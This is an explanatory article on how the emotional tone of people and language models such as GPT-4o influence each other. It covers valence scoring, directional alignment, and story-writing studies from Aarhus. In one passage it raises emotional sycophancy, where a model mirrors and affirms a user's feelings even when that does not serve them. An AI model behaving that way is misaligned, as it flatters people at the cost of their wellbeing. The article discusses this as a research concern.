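# Affective alignment between people and language models: who follows whose emotional tone

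## What is affective alignment between a person and a language model?

Affective alignment is any systematic relation between the emotional tones of two speakers in a conversation. Psychologists and linguists have studied it between people for decades, mostly under other names. Now that many people talk to chatbots such as ChatGPT every day, researchers also study it between a person and a language model, a computer program that writes text. "Alignment" here refers only to tone, though in writing about AI it more often refers to whether a system does what its makers intend.

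Suppose someone tells a chatbot that an export has failed for the third time and wasted an hour. The chatbot replies that this is an annoying way to lose an hour, that the error usually has a simple cause, and that the file size is a good place to start. The person answers, "OK, it's 4 GB." We can't tell from these three messages who adjusted their tone to whom. The chatbot's reply is calmer and a little sunnier than the complaint, but the chatbot may still have toned it down for this user, since it might have used exclamation marks in reply to a cheerful message. The person's second message is also calmer than the first, perhaps because of the reply, or perhaps because people who have complained once simply turn to fixing the problem.

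### Mirroring and convergence

Researchers usually begin by giving each message a valence score, a number for how positive or negative the text sounds. On a scale from −1 to +1, the complaint might score −0.6 and the reply +0.2. The score leaves out a lot, so a furious message and a despairing one can score the same, but it lets researchers compare thousands of messages.

Two patterns in these scores are easy to confuse. Mirroring means that one speaker's valence rises and falls with that of the other's preceding message, whether or not the two levels are equal. Convergence means that the gap between the two speakers' tones shrinks over the conversation. The invented scores below, for one user and two possible models, show how a model can mirror the user perfectly without ever converging.

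| Exchange | User | Model A | Gap to A | Model B | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Model A follows every change in the user's mood and stays exactly half a point above it. That constant half point is a baseline gap, the difference between the two speakers' average valence. It is also an example of positivity bias, a model's tendency to sound more positive than the message it answers. Model B scores 0.2 whatever the user writes, so it does no mirroring. The gap still narrows from 1.0 to 0.2 because the user's tone rises. Model B may not have caused that rise, since the export may just have started working.

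A pattern like Model A's appears in real data, though less neatly. In *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025) had visitors to a Danish science museum take turns writing stories with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The valence of GPT-4o's passages tracked the valence of the visitors' preceding passages, but GPT-4o's passages were more positive on average, by 0.072 on the study's scale.

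Which of the two patterns a study measures can change its conclusion about a model. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026), a study of almost 16,000 ChatGPT conversations, scores emotional alignment by how close the valence of a message is to that of the message before it. On this measure, Model A gets the same middling score in all five exchanges, and Model B scores higher by the fifth. Measuring closeness is reasonable, but a reader who mistakes it for responsiveness will draw the wrong conclusion about both models.

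The table compares each user message with the reply to it, so it can only show whether the model follows the user. Finding out whether the user follows the model requires comparing each reply with the user's next message. Mirroring measured separately for each speaker is called directional alignment.

### What a match in tone leaves open

When two people's messages grow gloomy together, one may have caught the other's gloom. The psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson gave the standard account of this process, called emotional contagion, in 1994. Hatfield, Bensman and colleagues (2014) restate it in three stages in *New Perspectives on Emotional Contagion*. People automatically mimic the faces, voices and postures of those they talk to. Feedback from their own muscles affects what they feel, and they come to feel a weaker version of the other person's emotion. On this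 view, an emotion includes conscious awareness, outward expression, nervous system activity and behaviour.

Text carries only part of one item in that package. A user whose messages become more positive may feel better, but may also just be polite or want to end the conversation. The model has no face to supply the feedback, and a valence score is not evidence of a feeling. Fundal and colleagues nonetheless use "emotional contagion" for the correlation between visitors' and the model's valence scores, which stretches the term a long way because they measured mirroring.

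Recognising an emotion is different from matching its tone. A model may correctly identify anger but answer in an even tone, or echo gloomy wording without being able to identify what the writer feels. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) cites work by Tak and Gratch in which the emotional inferences of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, agreed better with outside observers' judgments than with people's assessments of themselves. A chatbot could therefore match the tone of a message while misjudging how its writer feels.

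An empathic response doesn't have to match the other person's emotional tone, either. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, imagine a professor who answers a loud, very expressive student softly and with neutral affect, to bring the student to a more reserved manner. Similarly, Chiang and colleagues describe an analysis of psychotherapy transcripts in which therapists often slowed down when their patients sped up. The same review also reports that therapists who matched their clients' linguistic style more closely had a stronger rapport with them, and that those clients were less distressed after treatment. Good support therefore seems to involve matching on some features and holding back on others, so a low mirroring score could come from either a cold reply or a skilful one.

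### How people adapt to each other, and to computers

The oldest relevant theory, communication accommodation theory, began with accents. The social psychologist Howard Giles developed it in the early 1970s to explain why people change their way of speaking depending on whom they are talking to. Its core has changed little. According to *Communication Accommodation Theory: A theory in an evolving digital world* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025), speakers tend to converge on their partner's manner when they want to reduce social distance and diverge from it when they want to increase it. They may also carry on as before, which Giles and Ogay call maintenance. Giles uses "convergence" for any shift that makes one speaker more like the other, which is broader than a gap that shrinks over a conversation. The difference causes some confusion when chatbot researchers borrow the word.

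Giles and Ogay write that an important motive for converging is to gain approval, since people tend to like those who resemble them. Another is to make understanding easier. But a student who adopts a professor's way of talking may win the professor's respect and look like a traitor to other students. Status affects who adapts. When Larry King interviewed President Clinton on television, King shifted the pitch of his voice toward Clinton's. When he interviewed Vice-President Dan Quayle, a guest of lower standing, Quayle did more of the accommodating. One-sided adaptation therefore happens between people too, and a finding that a model adapts more than its user would not be odd in itself.

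Giles and Ogay warn that what a speaker measurably does, what the speaker intends and what the listener perceives can all differ. This warning applies to every study of tone in text. Their example is from Spain, at a time when custom reserved Catalan for talk among Catalans. When Castilian speakers tried to speak Catalan, Catalans often answered in Castilian. Measured as behavior, this is convergence, because the Catalan speaker switched to the other person's language. But the purpose was to exclude the outsider, who felt it as a rebuff.

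Accommodation theory explains adaptation mainly by what speakers want, whereas Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, explain it mainly by priming, which speakers do not control. Priming means that hearing a word or sentence structure makes it easier to produce the same one a moment later. In their interactive alignment account, this largely automatic process leads two speakers to use the same words and grammar, and eventually to form the same mental picture of what they are discussing. Their evidence includes a game in which two players in separate rooms described their positions in a maze to each other. Some pairs came to talk about shapes ("upside down T") and others about paths and turnings, but both players in a pair settled on the same scheme. *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004), a reply in the same journal, objects that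 automatic priming fails to explain much of what happens in dialogue, and that less automatic (though not fully deliberate) processes are also needed. The interactive alignment account covers words, grammar and meaning, so extending it to emotional tone is a guess, though a reasonable one.

The two theories suggest different predictions for chatbots. If alignment comes mostly from priming, people should pick up some of a chatbot's tone whatever they think of chatbots, because a cheerful word primes the reader no matter who or what produced it. If people adapt in order to be liked or to feel close, they should adapt to a chatbot only to the extent that they want these things from a machine.

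Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued in the 1990s that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers aren't people. This idea is called "computers are social actors". In the best-known experiment, published in 1994, a computer tutored students and praised its own performance, and the students then rated it. Students who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it higher than those who used an identical machine in another room (5.6 against 4.5 on the rating index), as if to spare its feelings. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked items for survival in a desert and then discussed the ranking with a computer. Students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer moved their rankings closer to the computer's. Merely putting the student and computer on a "blue team" made no difference.

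The politeness result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found ratings of 5.7 in both rooms. The original comparison used about 20 people. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it is familiar. Participants may also have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two were connected.

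I would not apply either result directly to chatbots, because neither experiment involved anything like one. In both, the computer avoided the word "I" and emotional language, both of which chatbots use freely. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) also points out that studies across this research programme typically relied on single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules. We need evidence from conversations with fluent, responsive programs to know whether people treat them as social partners and adapt their tone to them as they would to a person.

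### The model's side, and the two questions

A language model is a neural network that developers first train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from the conversation so far, so every reply depends partly on the user's wording and tone. A network with only this training will continue almost any text in almost any manner. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which they train the model on examples of good answers and often on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Post-training gives a chatbot much of its recognisable manner, including its patient, mildly cheerful tone.

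Both stages may affect how a model responds to tone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are sensitive to how politely a user writes, and suggests that they reproduce a link between rudeness and failed cooperation in the human text they learned from. Post-training might strengthen this sensitivity, or reduce it so that the model is equally pleasant to everyone.

Whether the model's tone follows the user's and whether the user's tone follows the model's are separate questions, and both have practical consequences. If models follow users, someone who writes in despair may get a despairing reply. In the worst case this becomes emotional sycophancy, in which a model mirrors and affirms a user's feelings even when that does not serve the user. A model that does not follow at all can sound insensitive when a user shares bad news. If users follow models, a single decision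 during post-training about how cheerful a chatbot is by default can affect how a great many people express themselves. If they do not, developers cannot rely on calm replies to calm users down.

It is also hard for users to notice any of this. Giles and Gardikiotis distinguish settings that people choose from adaptation that a machine carries out without telling them, and a shift in a chatbot's tone between messages is normally the second kind. Developers can look for such shifts in their records, but Mitiaeva and Xiao caution that judging a chatbot one reply at a time can mislead. In their data, adjacent messages grew less alike as conversations with ChatGPT went on, which can't be seen from a single reply.

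## How can researchers tell who is adapting to whom?

Most attempts to find out who adapts to whom start from valence scores, and a scoring error can easily be mistaken for a finding about the speakers. Suppose a chatbot answers an unhappy user with "I'm sorry, that sounds awful." A program that counts negative words will score both messages as negative, so the chatbot will appear to mirror the user's gloom, although most readers would call its reply kind.

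### How a message gets a valence score

The simplest method uses a list that gives each word a number, such as a positive one for "lovely" and a negative one for "awful". A program combines the numbers, with some rules for cases such as "not lovely". VADER is a widely used tool of this kind for English, and Sentida does the same for Danish. Word lists are quick to use and anyone can inspect them, but they miss feelings expressed without emotional words, as in "His side of the wardrobe is empty now".

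Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, measured how much this matters. They calculated the correlation between several methods' scores and human ratings of English and Danish literary sentences. Correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. VADER's correlation with the human ratings was 0.49. No method could have come close to 1, because the human raters correlated with each other at only 0.63.

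Trained classifiers did somewhat better, with two multilingual ones at 0.55 and 0.60. A classifier is a neural network that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories, usually positive, neutral and negative. It processes the whole sentence, so it handles context better. Researchers convert its label into a score using its confidence, so "positive" with a confidence of 0.67 becomes +0.67, and "neutral" becomes 0. The scores then cluster around three values, which is a serious drawback for studying mirroring. A user who goes from mildly annoyed to very annoyed may get nearly the same score twice, leaving almost no measured change to compare with the reply.

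Some classifiers sort text by emotion, so they can distinguish anger from sadness, which a single valence score can't do. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, a study of companion chatbots, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) used a classifier that had learned 27 emotions from Reddit comments, and analysed eight of them. They acknowledge that the labels carry any biases the classifier learned from its training data.

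Researchers can also have a language model score emotional tone. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate messages from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). A language model can detect irony and implication, but researchers have to decide how much of the conversation to show it. Read alone, "It happened again" could be good news or bad. Including the whole conversation makes the meaning clear, but the chatbot's cheerful reply may then influence the user's score and make the two speakers look more alike than they are. Heffner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate messages one at a time for their turn-by-turn analysis and used whole conversations for broader comparisons.

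Model raters need careful instructions because chatbots are polite almost all the time. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) instructs the rater to judge the feeling expressed about the subject, and not to count reassurance or politeness alone as more positive or sympathy alone as more negative. Without a rule like this, "Happy to help!" could raise the score of every reply and widen the baseline gap.

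The bias in a model's ratings may also change during a conversation. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot conversations, compares a language model's empathy ratings with those of five people. The model's ratings were higher than the people's by 0.18 points in early turns and by 0.50 in late ones. A study that relied on this model could report that chatbots become more empathic during a conversation even if they don't. The comparison was a small pilot and concerned empathy, not valence, but anyone who uses a model to track tone over time should check for the same drift.

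The last method, projection, starts from a sentence embedding, a long list of numbers with which a neural network represents a sentence's meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers take a set of clearly positive sentences and a set of clearly negative ones, average the embeddings in each set, and subtract the negative average from the positive one. The result, c, is an arrow that points from negative to positive. The averaging should cancel out everything about the sentences except their sentiment. The valence v of a new message with embedding e is its position along the arrow:

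v = e·c / ‖c‖

Here e·c means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖c‖ is the length of the arrow. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, with c = (3, 4) and e = (0.6, 0.2), then ‖c‖ = 5, e·c = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and v = 2.6/5 = 0.52. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) uses this formula to score stories that people and models wrote together.

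Projection reached 0.66 in the comparison with human ratings, the best result of the methods tested, and its scores spread out smoothly instead of bunching. It also works across different kinds of text. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) built an arrow from one collection of texts and tried it on others, and the correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.70. An arrow built partly from nineteenth-century Danish hymns worked almost as well on Facebook posts as one built from Facebook posts. The method's weak point is that neutral sentences lie to one side of the straight line between negative and positive ones, so the whole cloud of sentences curves like the banana in the title. This probably matters more for chatbots than for fiction, because so many messages to a chatbot are neutral and practical ("OK, it's 4 GB").

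Scoring errors can hide alignment or make it appear where there is none. Random errors weaken a correlation, but a reply often repeats the user's words, so both messages can contain the same error. If a method wrongly treats "deadline" as a negative word, it will score a message and a reply that both use it too low, and the two will seem to match in tone. Using two scoring methods with different weaknesses gives some protection. In the museum study, Fundal and colleagues first compared embeddings with lists of emotion words, found that the scores fell in a suspiciously narrow range, and added Sentida as a check.

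### From scores to a direction

A conversation alternates between user messages and model replies, written U₁, A₁, U₂, A₂ and so on. Researchers correlate Uₜ with Aₜ to measure how the model follows the user, and Aₜ₋₁ with Uₜ to measure how the user follows the model. In the invented five-exchange conversation below, every reply scores 0.3 higher than the message it answers. The last two columns show how similar each message is to the one just before it, calculated as 1 − |s − s′|, where s and s′ are the two scores.

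| Exchange | User | Reply | Similarity of reply to user's message | Similarity of user's message to previous reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.7 | – |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The model-follows-user correlation is 1.00, and the user-follows-model correlation is about 0.08. The baseline gap stays at 0.30 throughout, so there is no convergence. By these measures, the model mirrors the user perfectly and the user hardly follows the model. But the average similarity is 0.7 for the model and 0.6 for the user, which alone would suggest that both adapt about equally. The model's constant cheerfulness lowers its similarity score, as with Model A earlier, and the user's score is higher because their tone happens to land near the previous reply.

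Correlation is limited too, because it doesn't measure how far the reply moves. If the model's valence rose by only 0.1 whenever the user's rose by 1, the correlation would still be 1.00. A regression slope does measure this, and would be 0.1 in that case and 1 in the table. Fundal and Bizzoni put both directions into a single regression, with a term for the difference between the two slopes. This is good practice, because a reliable correlation in one direction and an unreliable one in the other do not establish that the two differ.

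If the same five user scores come in rising order (−0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and each reply is still 0.3 higher, the user-follows-model correlation rises from 0.08 to 0.99, although the replies had no influence on the user in either version. Moods and topics persist, so a user's message usually resembles their previous one. A model that copies the tone of each user message will therefore seem to predict the tone of the next.

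Cross-lagged regression is the usual remedy. It predicts each message from both speakers' previous messages at once:

Uₜ = b₀ + b₁Uₜ₋₁ + b₂Aₜ₋₁ + error

The coefficient b₁ measures how much the user's own tone persists, and b₂ measures what the model's reply adds, in effect by comparing users who had sounded equally positive but received replies of different valence. A second regression does the same for the model's messages. Heffner and colleagues use this pair of regressions for conversations about emotional topics.

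The remedy fails on the invented conversation. Aₜ₋₁ is always Uₜ₋₁ plus 0.3, so equally positive messages always get equally positive replies, and no calculation can separate b₁ from b₂. Real models don't mirror users this exactly, but a milder form of the problem remains. The more closely a model follows its users, the less researchers can learn from its conversations about whether users also follow the model.

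Cross-lagged regression can also mislead when the model detects the user's mood more accurately than the scoring method does. For example, a user writes a sarcastic message, which the method scores as positive. The model detects the sarcasm and replies soberly, and the user's next message is openly angry. The reply then appears to have worsened the user's mood, when it only reflected a mood that the first score had missed.

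### Counting words and comparing whole conversations

Style coordination does without valence scores. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, define it for one type of word at a time, such as articles or negations, as

P(b|a) − P(b)

P(b) is the share of a speaker's replies that contain the word type, and P(b|a) is the share that contain it when the partner's preceding message also contained it. If 20% of a user's messages contain a negative emotion word, but the share rises to 30% after a model reply that contains one, the user's score is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A negative score means that the speaker uses the word type less often than usual after the partner has used it.

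Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee prefer this measure to a correlation because a correlation treats presence and absence alike. If one speaker asks "What?" and the other answers with a sentence that contains an article, a correlation counts the pair as a mismatch, though nobody would call using the article a failure to adapt.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applies the measure to ChatGPT and its users, mostly for function words such as pronouns and prepositions. The two sides are hard to compare because chatbots usually write much longer messages. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee point out that the score equals the covariance (how far two things vary together) divided by P(a), the share of the partner's messages that contain the word type. Suppose a type of word occurs in 90% of a chatbot's messages and 50% of a user's, and the covariance is 0.03 in both directions. The chatbot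 scores 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06, and the user scores 0.03 / 0.9 = 0.033. The chatbot appears to adapt almost twice as much only because the user uses the word type less often. Researchers therefore need to check the effect of message length before treating a gap of this size as a difference in adaptation.

Style coordination is also local, since it compares each message only with the one before. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, ask instead whether speakers grow more similar to their own partner than to speakers in other conversations. They report a gradual change in users' pronouns that Blevins does not find, though both studies use logs from the same ChatGPT collection. Both results may be right because, as Blevins notes, a speaker who coordinates at a steady rate can still become more and more similar to their partner.

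Chu and colleagues compare whole conversations using dynamic time warping, which lines up two series of scores as closely as possible by letting either one run ahead or lag behind. For example, a user's one angry message can match two tense replies in a row. The method then adds up the remaining differences. To estimate the total expected by chance, they made 1,000 random pairings of users and chatbots from different conversations. Real partners' scores were closer than those of random pairs, so the chatbots had not simply followed the same emotional pattern with everyone.

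This comparison can't show who adapted, because the total is the same whichever speaker leads. To determine that, Chu and colleagues rely on separate tests of how chatbots answer individual messages. Random pairing also removes the shared topic along with any influence. A user writing about a break-up might be matched with a chatbot discussing a video game, and their tones would differ even if no chatbot ever adapted to anyone.

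### Other reasons for two tones to move together

A shared topic affects both speakers' tone. If a conversation passes from a lost job to a planned holiday, the user and the model will both sound happier, even if neither pays attention to the other's tone. To test for this, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compare how well a message predicts the next reply with how well it predicts a later reply by the same partner. The topic is usually still the same two messages later, so a clear drop in how well the message predicts the reply suggests an influence more immediate than topic, and they found a drop.

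Their dialogues came from film scripts, however. The characters coordinated even though the social benefits of coordinating, such as the other speaker's approval, would go to them and not to the scriptwriters who chose the words. Writers seem to reproduce coordination because conversation sounds that way to them. A language model has learned from enormous amounts of human conversation, so it might well do the same.

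*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network of AI agents where messages are spread over days. It argues that a shared topic should make posts and comments similar on the same day, whereas contagion should make today's posts predict tomorrow's comments. In a chat, by contrast, influence should be strongest in the very next message, because that message is a direct reply. The right delay to test therefore depends on how people and programs read the messages.

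Extreme scores tend to be followed by more moderate ones. A user whose first message scores −0.9 will probably sound less negative in the next one whatever the chatbot says, partly because the worst moments pass and partly because extreme scores often contain some error. Studies that select highly emotional messages, such as the one by Chu and colleagues, have to allow for this before concluding that a chatbot calmed anyone.

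In the museum study, Fundal and colleagues divided each visitor's session into early, middle and late stages and measured the gap between the visitor's tone and the model's in each. Changes in the gap from early to middle tended to reverse from middle to late, with a slope of −0.68 for visitors and −0.45 for simulated sessions between two models. The researchers call this a rubber-band effect, but it could be noise. If the three gaps were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the slope would be −0.5, because an unusually large gap in the middle raises the first change and lowers the second by the same amount. The simulated result is close to that value, and the visitors' steeper slope could come from somewhat noisier scores in the middle stage.

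Correlations from short conversations are unreliable. Even if the two speakers' tones were unrelated, correlations over ten exchanges would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.33. In the ten-exchange stories that Fundal and Bizzoni collected, the standard deviation was 0.39, so most of the variation between stories may be chance. A high correlation in a single story therefore doesn't show that its writer adapts strongly. The average over 87 stories is much more reliable, with a standard error of about 0.04.

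The same noise creates false asymmetry when researchers ignore the sign of the difference between the two directions. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026) compares human–model pairs with pairs of two people and pairs of two models. When both partners are people, neither is "the user", so the study takes the absolute difference between the two directional correlations, after a standard transformation that stretches the scale near −1 and 1. Absolute differences are never negative, so chance differences can't cancel out. For two equally adaptive partners, chance alone would produce a value of roughly 0.44 with ten exchanges and about 0.48 with nine. The human–model stories had nine, so their expected chance value is slightly higher. The study also measures the baseline gap as an absolute difference, so the same caution applies.

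Pooling many conversations can also make a model seem to follow changes in users' emotions when it doesn't. A model might read the user's first message, pick a suitable tone and never change it, so that it is cheerful with cheerful users and subdued with sad ones. Across thousands of conversations, the valence of users and replies would correlate strongly, even though the model never responds to changes within a conversation. Heffner and colleagues report a pooled relation between the overall tone of users and that of the chatbot. Part of it could reflect the assigned topics, which ranged from gratitude to depression, so they also checked that it held within each topic. Differences between users who discussed the same topic could still contribute to it. The cleanest solution is to calculate the correlation separately for each conversation, or to subtract each speaker's average in that conversation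 before pooling.

### What an experiment would add

All these corrections try to estimate, from existing conversations, what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. An experiment can vary the reply directly. Before each answer, a program could randomly assign the chatbot to write warmly or flatly, with the same information in both versions. On average, users who got a warm reply would then have had the same mood, topic and history as those who got a flat one. Persistence, shared topics and drift to the middle would affect both groups equally, so a difference in the next message would have to come from the reply. Random assignment also ensures that equally positive messages get different replies, which doesn't happen when a chatbot always matches the user's tone.

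*Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) compares a chatbot that responds to users' emotions with one that stays neutral. It also shows how to check that such a manipulation works. Measured with VADER, the neutral version scored within 0.1 of zero in 63 of 68 replies, and the responsive version matched the user's non-neutral tone in 82 of 91. The design is suited to studying what a responsive chatbot does for users, but less suited to testing whether users follow a particular reply, because the responsive version's tone still depends on what the user has just written.

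The model's side is easier to test because a model, unlike a person, can answer the same message afresh each time. Researchers can write one request in an angry, a neutral and a cheerful version, send each to the model many times, and compare the replies.

Random assignment would not correct errors in the scoring, and it is hard to change a reply's tone without changing anything else. A warm reply tends to be longer and to contain more reassurance, and users may react to that. Researchers also have to choose how often to randomize the tone. Randomizing it before every reply yields many comparisons per user, but a chatbot that switches between warm and flat may seem odd enough to change how people write to it. Randomizing once per conversation avoids this and lets any influence build up, but requires far more people.

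## Who adapts when people and models write stories together?

In three studies, researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark examined who adapts to whose emotional tone when a person and a language model take turns continuing a story. They did not randomly vary the tone of the replies in any of the studies, so they inferred influence from the order of the passages.

Stories are a good test of who adapts to whom in one respect, because each partner has to take account of the other's last passage to make sense. But a story's tone depends on its plot, and a writer in an excellent mood can write about a famine. Even for ordinary writing, *Emotional Words*, a study of how writers and readers label the same texts, treats as an open question whether the emotion that others find in a text matches what its author felt. None of the three studies measured how the writers felt.

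### The museum stories

The first study took place during a nine-day event at the university's science museums. Visitors, alone or in groups, typed a passage of at least 20 characters at one of three stations, and GPT-4o continued it with up to 70 tokens (words or parts of words). They could continue for as long as they liked, and then the next visitors took over the same story. A new story began at each station every morning, making 27 in all. There were 768 sessions and 3,230 exchanges in total, so each story had an average of 28 sets of authors, who stayed for about four exchanges each.

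To find out which patterns depended on people, Fundal and colleagues simulated the whole event with a second language model playing the visitors. They kept the number of sessions and the number of exchanges in each session the same. For every real and simulated story, they calculated the correlation in each direction. The table gives a t statistic for each set of 27 correlations, which is the average correlation divided by its standard error. Values above about 2.06 are unlikely to arise by chance.

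| | Visitors and GPT-4o | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Reply follows visitor (or simulated visitor) | 4.22 | 9.03 |
| Visitor (or simulated visitor) follows reply | −0.09 | 3.68 |

GPT-4o's emotional tone followed the visitors', with no sign of the reverse (p = .93). When two models wrote together, each followed the other's tone. The researchers conclude that "humans resist convergence with AI responses" and keep their emotional autonomy.

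In the simulated stories, which involved no people, the model that replied also followed its partner's emotional tone more closely than the model that played the visitor did. Fundal and colleagues found no reliable difference between the size of this imbalance and the one with real visitors (p = .33). Part of the imbalance may therefore come from the two roles, such as who opens each exchange and who completes it.

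It isn't obvious why the roles should matter, because once a story is under way each passage responds to the one before. The model playing the visitors did start each session with only the last exchange in memory, while its partner had the whole story. But a writer with less of the story to work from should rely more on the last passage, not less.

Changes of author are a more likely problem for the real visitors. About 23% of the comparisons between a reply and the next visitor passage span a handover, so they compare GPT-4o's answer to one group with the first passage by another. The newcomers could page back through the story, but most didn't. The instructions also asked them to discuss their first contribution before typing it, so many probably started with an idea of their own. Handovers can weaken the measured link from GPT-4o to the visitors but not the reverse link, because GPT-4o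 always answered the people who had just written.

It is still a little strange that this correlation is almost exactly zero. If visitors had kept roughly the same tone from one passage to the next, GPT-4o's mirroring alone would have made it positive. Either their tone varied a great deal, or they tended to shift in the opposite direction from GPT-4o's tone, which offset their own consistency. Only the second explanation would show resistance. A cross-lagged regression on the texts, which the researchers have published, could help distinguish the two.

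### The rubber-band effect

In sessions with at least three exchanges, the second change in the gap between the partners' tones tended to undo the first (slopes of −0.68 for visitors' sessions and −0.45 for simulated ones). Fundal and colleagues suggest that constraints built into the model keep returning the conversation to its baseline.

Noise produces the same pattern. In the three invented sessions below, the true gap is always 0.1, and each session contains one outlier of 0.4.

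| Session | Early gap | Middle gap | Late gap | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

The best straight line through the two columns of changes has a slope of exactly −0.5, although nothing pulled anyone back to anything. Session B is responsible, because its freak score enters both changes with opposite signs. In general, if the three gaps are independent of each other, the slope is

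−s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁² is the variance of the early gaps and s₂² the variance of the middle ones. When the two variances are equal, this is −0.5.

Economists know the problem from school test scores. A school may do unusually well one year because of a talented class, or badly because a dog barked in the parking lot during the test, so it appears to improve and then decline, or the reverse. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *Volatility in School Test Scores*, show that the correlation between one year's change and the next should be −0.5 if every change is temporary and 0 if every change lasts. Multiplying the correlation by −2 therefore estimates the share of the variation in changes that is temporary. In North Carolina they found correlations between −0.25 and −0.4, so 50 to 80% of that variation was temporary.

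If the slope is treated as a correlation, the same arithmetic implies that about 90% of the variation in the simulated sessions was temporary. For the visitors, whose slope was −0.68, the figure would be 136%, which is impossible, so equal noise in all three stages can't be the whole explanation.

Uneven stages may account for some of the rest. Four exchanges can't be split equally into three stages. If the early stage has two and the others have one each, the middle gap is based on a single exchange and has twice the variance of the early gap. Noise alone then gives a slope of −0.67. The simulated sessions had the same lengths, so this can't by itself explain why their slope was shallower. But if the gap between two models drifted slowly while the gap between a visitor and GPT-4o varied sharply from one exchange to the next, the simulated slope would have moved toward 0 and the visitors'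 slope would have stayed near the value expected from noise. The visitors' passages did vary more in tone.

A simple check would be to shuffle the exchanges within each session many times and recalculate the slope each time. Noise gives about the same slope in any order, so if there is a real pull toward a baseline, the slope for the true order should differ from the shuffled slopes. Until someone does this, the rubber-band effect is not good evidence of anything about GPT-4o or its users. Even a real effect would not show which partner changed tone, because the gap depends on both partners' tones.

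### One writer, one model, ten exchanges

Unlike the first study, the second, from April 2026, kept the same two authors throughout each story. Fundal and Bizzoni recruited 91 people, with an average age of 24, through a university in Denmark. Each person wrote one story in English with a randomly assigned model: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5. Each story consisted of ten exchanges, in which the person and the model each wrote passages of about 25 to 30 words. Both received the same instructions, and the people knew that they were writing with a model. The researchers excluded four stories, mostly because the writer had typed gibberish, which left 87.

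This time the average correlations in both directions were above zero, at 0.232 for the model following the writer and 0.091 for the writer following the model (p = .035). A regression confirmed that the difference between the directions was reliable (p = .010).

The museum result may be compatible with the controlled study, in which people followed the model about 0.4 times as closely as it followed them. If museum visitors had done the same, and the correlations had varied equally in both directions, the expected t statistic for visitors would have been about 1.7, below the 2.06 needed for statistical significance. The museum study would therefore have failed to detect such weak following more often than not.

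Both effects are small. When a writer's passage was one point more positive, the model's reply was on average only 0.23 points more positive. A correlation of that size means the writer's tone accounts for about 5% of the variation in the reply's tone. In one story, about a girl in a small town, a hopeful passage from the writer scored 0.80, and the model's continuation, in which "she quickly dismisses the latter", scored −0.79. A plot needs setbacks, and a partner who supplies one is still responding to the previous passage, even though the two valence scores have opposite signs.

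The 0.091 for writers following the model may not reflect following, because the persistence of the writers' own tone could produce it. A correlation of about 0.4 between a writer's successive passages would be enough, since multiplying it by the 0.232 for the model following writers gives 0.093. Fundal and Bizzoni did not include the writer's previous valence in their regression, although they found that writers stayed closer in meaning to their own last passage than to the model's. The difference between the two directions is therefore the reliable result, and it remains uncertain whether people followed the model at all.

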